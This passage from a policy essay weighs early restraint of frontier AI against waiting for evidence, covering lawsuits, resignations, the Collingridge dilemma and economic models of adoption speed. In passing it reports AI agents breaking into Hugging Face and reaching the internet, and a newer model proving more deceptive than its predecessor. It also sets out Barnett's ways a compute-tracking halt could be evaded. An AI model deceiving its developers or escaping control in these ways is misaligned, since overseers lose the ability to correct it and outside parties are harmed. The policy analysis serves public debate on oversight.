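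Surveys can't show how much the break-in changed opinion, because Pew interviewed people in June, before the attack, and the autumn polls used different questions.

### Suing to stop the next model

On 12 November four non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want an immediate court order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). The suit relies on a broad California law against unfair business practices. The non-profits say they have been harmed themselves because they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

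Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes Musk on the destruction of civilisation and cites a filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. California law also bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI acted on its own.

Still, freezing a whole industry under a general consumer law would be a very large step for a judge. The order would also be hard to apply. If a new model is better at programming and worse at chemistry, the court would have to decide whether it is "more capable". And the order would bind five American companies but no Chinese ones, so it could not delay the world's frontier by much more than the American lead over China.

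State governments have asked for narrower restrictions. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said that it had paused training its most capable models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. This seems to be the pause it began after an agent reached the internet, so Florida's request probably didn't cause it, and OpenAI resumed training before any ruling. Eight other states want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Nobody knows how to show that, so the order might amount to a ban.

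California's 16 November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may have the best chance of changing how a developer works. It concerns actual events, including the losses of control that OpenAI itself reported. The state argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its value to society. No court has ruled on any of this.

In an earlier suit, filed in June 2023, anonymous plaintiffs asked a federal court to pause access to OpenAI's products and work on them until the company put safeguards in place. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* describes a complaint of nearly 160 pages that cited the risk to humanity. OpenAI still went on selling and improving ChatGPT.

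Lawsuits can also work by frightening investors, though there is little sign of that so far. The November elections unsettled some investors, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Police had just arrested five people protesting against the sale, but the protesters were worried about a financial crash rather than rogue AI.

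### Quitting, and threatening to quit

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge of public attention to the danger. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

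On 8 October, Bengio published an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Some people who share his fears disagree. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed at the company, although he puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%.

Whether leaving an AI company helps depends on who fills the job. If the company can hire someone equally skilled but less careful, it will work just as fast and lose some of its caution. If such people are scarce, it will slow down a little. AI now does a growing share of the research, so each departure will slow a company less than it would have a few years ago. But people can speak more freely to voters and judges after they leave.

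No developer has named a resignation as its reason for changing anything. In the clearest case of staff changing a decision, the employees had stayed at the company and had influence because they could still leave. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, the political fund that opposes strict AI laws, and planned to give another $25 million. In June the fund helped defeat Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law on frontier AI, in a primary election. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped the second gift, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

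### Does fear pick the right targets?

People most fear the risks they can picture. In the October poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. That order is sensible as a judgement of likelihood, but it is a poor guide to where laws are most needed. People can protest at a data centre, but they have nowhere to protest against a model that a company secretly uses to build its successor. The protesters can't tell whether a data centre will train a frontier model or store photographs, and stopping it doesn't make any developer more careful. Fear of reactors after nuclear accidents similarly led some countries to burn more coal, which kills far more people than nuclear power does.

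Public fear of AI can also make it riskier for companies to speak honestly about the dangers. The non-profits' suit is stronger because Anthropic's executives have spoken openly about catastrophe, and lawyers at every developer will have noticed that a quieter company would have given the non-profits less to quote. If the most worried employees also take Bengio's advice, the public may hear less from inside the companies than it does now.

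These objections are serious, but they compare fear with a wiser influence that would otherwise have changed the law, and it is hard to find one. Expert reports and company promises had accumulated since 2023 without producing a federal statute. Frightened voters changed Texas policy in about a year. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, but he endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser quoted by NDTV Profit, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money.

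The politicians who won in November may still not pass anything. A federal law needs 60 votes in the Senate and either the president's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto, so a minority can block it. These politicians can refuse a permit more easily than they can write a good rule for testing unreleased models.

American drug law is an example of what can happen when legislators write a law in a hurry. In 1962 a bill to regulate medicines was losing its strongest provisions in the Senate when newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sleeping pill, had caused severe birth defects in Europe. Within three months, Congress unanimously passed a tougher version, which mainly differed from earlier law by making companies prove that a new drug works. Thalidomide worked but wasn't safe, and an official had already kept it off the American market under the old law.

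## Whether to restrain early or wait for evidence

Legislators who wait for a disaster, as Congress did with thalidomide, know what they want to prevent, but they act too late to help the first victims, and a product that people already depend on may be hard to remove. If they act sooner, they have to guess what the harm will be and may restrict the wrong thing.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University in Britain, gave this problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can still control it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as he wrote in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

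AI since 2020 fits this description fairly well. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, wrote fluent paragraphs but often got its facts wrong. Nobody knew whether larger models would be able to write software or act on their own. Few companies were training such models, customers had to apply for access to GPT-3, and hardly anyone's work depended on it. As of December 2026, people know that AI agents can break into outside companies and that a new model can be more deceptive than the last. But AI now has more than a billion users, companies have spent enormous sums on it, and some models' weights are already public.

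Collingridge's dilemma doesn't fit AI perfectly, though. Few people would have resisted control in 2020, but no agency had the staff or the legal power to impose it. Some kinds of control are easier now. The EU can fine developers, and the United States restricts chip exports. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) points out that the dilemma rests on assumptions about time as well as about knowledge and power. It assumes that a technology passes from an early stage to a late one. AI developers keep training more capable models, so the next model is always at an early stage, even though the companies and data centres behind it are not.

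*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law article that reviews forty years of cases, finds that the dilemma is real but that regulators can often escape it. They have done well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. For example, they let millions of polluting cars onto the roads and cleaned them up later, which was acceptable only because the damage built up slowly. They have struggled when the harm worked in a new way, as with CFCs and the ozone layer, and when nobody could define the technology precisely. The article places AI among these hard-to-define technologies and warns that researchers easily get around clumsy early bans, as they did with bans on cloning and stem-cell work.

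AI poses both familiar and new kinds of risk. AI-assisted hacking is a new way of doing familiar damage, so governments don't need to wait long before acting on it. Losing control of a very capable model would be a new kind of harm, which makes the dilemma of whether to restrain early or wait for evidence much more serious.

Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure. A frontier data centre has all four. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier to correct than one with published weights. Collingridge also thought that competition makes mistakes harder to correct, because rivals concentrate on perfecting the same design and stop exploring others.

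### Who has to prove what

The precautionary principle favours early action. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. Thierer (2014), an opponent of the principle, describes a much stronger version in *Permissionless Innovation*, under which developers may not proceed until they prove that an invention will not cause any harm. Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), a post from Thierer's side of the debate, admits that precaution is often less rigid than its critics suggest. Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* criticises some policymakers for treating any precaution as luddism.

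Thierer argues instead that "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default". He would have governments step in beforehand only if someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. Otherwise they should deal with problems as they appear, mainly through existing law, education and social pressure. His favourite example is the internet, which flourished after the US government lifted its limits on commercial use around 1990. The example shows how much a restriction can hold back, but it is weaker evidence against precaution, because the limits existed to reserve a publicly funded network for government business.

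Strong precaution can also kill people, by causing delay. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every option, including regulation. It works especially badly for medicines. An article in Communications of the ACM attributes up to 15,000 deaths to American regulators' slow approval of misoprostol, an ulcer drug. The article argues for permissionless innovation, so its figure may be too high, but the same mechanism leads ethics boards to refuse vaccine trials. The Rio version of the principle avoids Sunstein's objection only by leaving open which threats are serious enough to act on and which measures are worth their cost.

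Permissionless innovation works badly when the people who profit from a technology also control the evidence about it. After refinery accidents in 1924 left workers dying in violent insanity, experts warned an American hearing the following year that adding lead to petrol would damage public health. According to the European Environment Agency, an equally effective alcohol additive was available, and experts judged it cleaner, but companies chose lead. For decades almost all the research came from the industry, so critics had little data with which to make a compelling case. Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* finds that fifty years passed before challenges from scientists, courts and regulators had any influence.

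In practice, the two principles overlap. The Communications of the ACM article, which argues for a permissive default for AI, makes an exception for "killer robots" and threats to human existence. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, which defends precaution, accepts that regulators have to weigh the harm of being too strict against the harm of being too lax. The two sides still disagree about who must produce the evidence. Developers hold most of the evidence about their unreleased AI models, as the industry held most of the evidence about leaded petrol. Even people who would otherwise let developers go ahead therefore have a good reason to make them test their models and publish what they find.

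### What a year of waiting is worth

Suppose a technology is worth 100 if it turns out to be safe and costs 500 if it turns out to be harmful, and the chance of harm is 10%. Adopting it now is worth

$$0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 500 = 40$$

Waiting a year costs 5% of the value. If the technology is harmful, a year of study has an even chance of revealing this in time, and then nobody adopts it. The chance of adopting a harmful technology falls from 10% to 5%, so waiting is worth

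$$0.95 \times (0.9 \times 100 - 0.05 \times 500) \approx 62$$

If we learn nothing during the year, waiting is worth only 95% of 40, or 38. So delay is worthwhile only when it gives us enough of a chance to discover the harm. In this example, waiting is better than adopting as long as that chance is more than about 4% over the year.

| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Adopt now | 40 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 38 |
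| Wait a year, with an even chance of finding any harm | 62 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing, but use the time to cut the chance of harm to 8% | 49 |
| Try it at a tenth of full scale for a year, with an even chance of finding any harm | 59 |

The trial is worth a little less than waiting because a harmful technology would do a tenth of its damage during the trial. The figure leaves out any benefit from the trial. But people can learn things from a trial that they couldn't learn by waiting.

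People can also wait too long. If each further year has an even chance of revealing any harm not yet found, waiting two years is worth about 70, three years 72 and four years 71, because by the fourth year too little remains to be discovered to justify the delay. If people could correct the mistake easily, so that the loss from a harmful technology was 50 instead of 500, adopting now would be worth 85 and waiting a year only 83. This arithmetic supports Collingridge's advice, because it shows that people have less reason to delay a decision that is easier to reverse.

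### When time alone brings the evidence

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, every industry using it suffers damage, and some can't switch back to the old one. The damage is worse if the technology has improved more by then.

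Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year is a reason to think that it isn't. If the initial chance of a disaster is $\mu_0$ and a disaster that is coming arrives at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, then after *t* quiet years the chance has fallen to

$$\mu(t) = \frac{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t}}{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t} + 1 - \mu_0}$$

Acemoglu and Lensman use a starting chance of 20% and an average wait of 20 years, so $\lambda$ is 0.05. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40.

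An industry should switch when what it gains each year exceeds the loss it risks:

$$\text{gain per year} > \mu \times \lambda \times \eta \times \text{loss if it can't switch back}$$

Here *η*, set at one half, is the chance that the industry can't switch back. The right-hand side is 0.5% of the possible loss at first and about 0.2% after 20 years without a disaster. Industries where a disaster would do the least damage should therefore switch first, and the most dangerous ones last. The pace of switching should be slow at first and faster later. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, the last industry should switch after about 40 years.

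If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption for two reasons. The technology can do more damage, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay gives up only a small share of them. This holds only when the damage would exceed what the technology produces. When the possible damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

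Unregulated companies switch to a new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Industries may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A tax set separately for each industry would correct both mistakes. If governments can't set such a tax, they can at least ban the technology from the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

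The 40- and 60-year figures are not reliable forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. The 60-year figure also depends heavily on a growth rate of 3.8%, just below the model's 4% discount rate, and the best rate of adoption falls to zero as the gap between them closes. More importantly, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology, and that the technology keeps improving even if nobody buys it. Neither assumption holds for AI, because developers learn from users and buy chips with the money users pay them.

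### Speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, drop the first of those assumptions. In their model, people learn both as time passes and as a company builds or sells more of the technology. Learning by doing is risky because the company can't undo what it has built, while learning by waiting is safe but postpones the benefits.

Regulation is difficult because the company may know more than the regulator, and because it cares less than society does about harm or gains more than society does from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. Under that rule, the regulator works out how fast she would expand the technology if the decision were hers alone, given what she knows. She makes that speed the maximum, revises it as evidence comes in, and otherwise leaves the company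 alone.

The maximum works because a company that goes as fast as the rule allows gives society what the regulator would have chosen anyway, while one that goes slower has probably seen something worrying. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society is, society should welcome its caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, then of the rules with the same worst-case guarantee, the maximum is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. That matters because a company may ignore a limit it expects the regulator to drop.

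The proofs don't establish where the limit should be, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that question, along with enforcement, to democratic debate. A speed limit also can't help if the company is more cautious than society, perhaps because it fears lawsuits. And the model contains only one company, so no rival can overtake it. In practice, if a limit binds one American developer, another developer could take its place.

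Koh and Sanguanmoo also write that, with hindsight, the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause "seems premature", because more powerful models haven't caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. They are probably right about what people have learned, but the lack of significant harm is a weaker argument than it looks. In the example above, the technology turns out to be safe nine times out of ten, so waiting usually looks unnecessary afterwards, even though it was the better choice at the time. Their paper dates from June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The damage was limited, but the incident makes it harder to treat the record so far as reassuring.

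### What could people learn about AI without building it?

During a halt to more capable models, researchers could still study the existing ones. They could look for ways to detect deception, test whether monitoring works, and fix weaknesses before they carry over to the next model. OpenAI did some of this during its 11-day pause. Governments could also use the time to write technical standards, which the EU lacked when it postponed part of its AI Act, partly for that reason. Koh and Sanguanmoo include this kind of benefit in an extension of their model, where waiting gives people time to make a harmful technology safe. In the table above, this raised the value of a year's wait from 38 to 49, even though no new evidence arrived during the year.

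It is much harder to learn how a more capable model will behave. OpenAI had to train GPT-6.1 Astra to discover that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. Studying the older model might have suggested this, but couldn't have confirmed it. So a pause probably becomes less valuable once researchers have done the most useful work on the models they have, as it does after the third year in the example.

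There is a case for building advanced AI in small steps, with time to study each model before training the next. People can learn from a model's failures only if they survive them and can still correct the model, so after a large jump in capability they might discover a problem too late to fix it. Nobody knows how to measure in advance how large a jump is too large, which is a reason to take more care as models become more capable.

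### How governments could lose the option

Waiting for evidence assumes that governments will still be able to restrain AI once they have it. Peter Barnett doubts this in *The Closing Window* (2026). He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, and is not the same person as Matthew Barnett, who thinks AI's future is already determined.

He starts from a plan for an international halt. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that makes the ban easier to evade, and inspect one another. People could keep using today's models. The plan focuses on training because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable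 drive, so once somebody has trained a dangerous model, no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

He then describes 15 ways in which such a plan could become unworkable. He rates five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible. The table lists the most important ones with his ratings, and the last column gives a rough judgement of how well the evidence supports each.

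| What goes wrong | Reversing it | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread until nobody can track them | Difficult | Fairly strong: smuggling is real and smaller countries are buying more, though most capacity is still in a few large data centres |
| Many countries learn to make advanced chips | Difficult | Weak for the next few years, since new manufacturing methods take decades |
| Developers train large models across many small sites | Difficult | Moderate: companies publish research on it |
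| Better methods cut the compute that a dangerous model needs | Almost impossible | Strong on the direction, weak on the speed |
| Someone trains a dangerous model, or its weights get out | Almost impossible | Strong once it happens; nobody knows when it will |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult | Mixed: use is growing, but so is support for slowing down |
| Major powers refuse inspections | Reversible | Strong at present |

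Better methods are the most serious problem, because they would keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability even if every chip stayed where it is. Estimates of the reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose a dangerous model would need 100,000 chips today, and governments can't detect groups of fewer than 100. The requirement would fall a thousandfold, enough to train the model undetected, in a little over six years at the slow rate and less than two at the fast one. A plan that depends on counting chips might therefore last for most of a decade or fail before negotiations are finished. Restricting research would slow the fall in compute requirements, but this is one of the hardest parts of the plan to enforce, especially if AI systems do the research.

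Peter Barnett doesn't ask governments to stop AI now. He wants them to prepare:

- find out where the chips are, fit new ones with location tracking, and encourage small customers to rent chips rather than buy them
- keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places
- develop ways to check what a data centre is running without seeing everything it does
- require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and perhaps accept resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants
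- begin exchanging information with China

Most of these measures would be useful for milder policies too, including an American speed limit. But two of them conflict. Concentrated chip-making makes inspection easier, but the United States maintains it largely by denying equipment to China, which adds to China's suspicion of American safety proposals and could make an agreement on inspection harder to reach. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite distrusting each other.

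He also admits that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. His argument is reasonable for cheap preparations but poor for expensive ones, because someone could have said in any year since 2020 that the point of no return might be near, and could keep saying so indefinitely.

### Early mistakes and the cost of delay

Rules can become entrenched just as technologies can. *Radical Optionality* warns that governments may lock in badly designed rules if they act too early, and may no longer be able to act if they wait too long. Thresholds based on training compute, for example, make less sense now that so much progress comes from post-training, yet companies, lawyers and regulators have already organised their work around them. Legislators can reduce this problem by giving a rule an expiry date or letting a regulator update it, although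 the regulator could then also weaken the rule under pressure.

*Radical Optionality* recommends building the capacity to govern AI before deciding how to use that capacity. A government that hires experts and learns to test models can act faster later, and loses little if the danger turns out to be small. Liability also postpones the decision, because a court sets the penalty after the harm happens. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that the best approach depends critically on how large the possible harm is compared with the benefits. Liability is suited to harms that a company can pay for, but it would do little to deter a disaster that bankrupted the company or left nobody to sue.

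If AI would speed up medicine, delaying it would also mean that some people die before they can benefit. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, argue that full automation could bring cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today. Acemoglu and Lensman's model leaves out the loss to people who die waiting, because its household lives forever and can always enjoy the benefits later.

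About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to six million deaths that AI could have prevented. With about eight billion people alive, a year's delay would save as many lives as it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by 0.075 percentage points. Someone should accept the delay if they think the danger is large and a year of work would reduce it noticeably, but not if they think we would learn nothing in that year. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would give much more weight to preventing extinction.

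The six million is also invented, and probably high for the first years. New drugs still need trials, which AI can shorten only so far, and hospitals can keep using and improving today's medical AI while developers hold back the next frontier model. For driverless cars, a more concrete case, the Communications of the ACM article cites a model in which a 5% regulatory delay causes 15,500 additional road deaths and a 25% delay causes 112,400. Those estimates depend on driverless cars being much safer than human drivers, which a regulator can't assume of an early, unproven car.

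The harm from delay depends on what governments restrain. If optimists about AI's medical benefits are right, a long halt to all AI progress could lead to a great many preventable deaths. A pause on only the most capable general models would lead to fewer, and a register of chips would delay hardly any cures.
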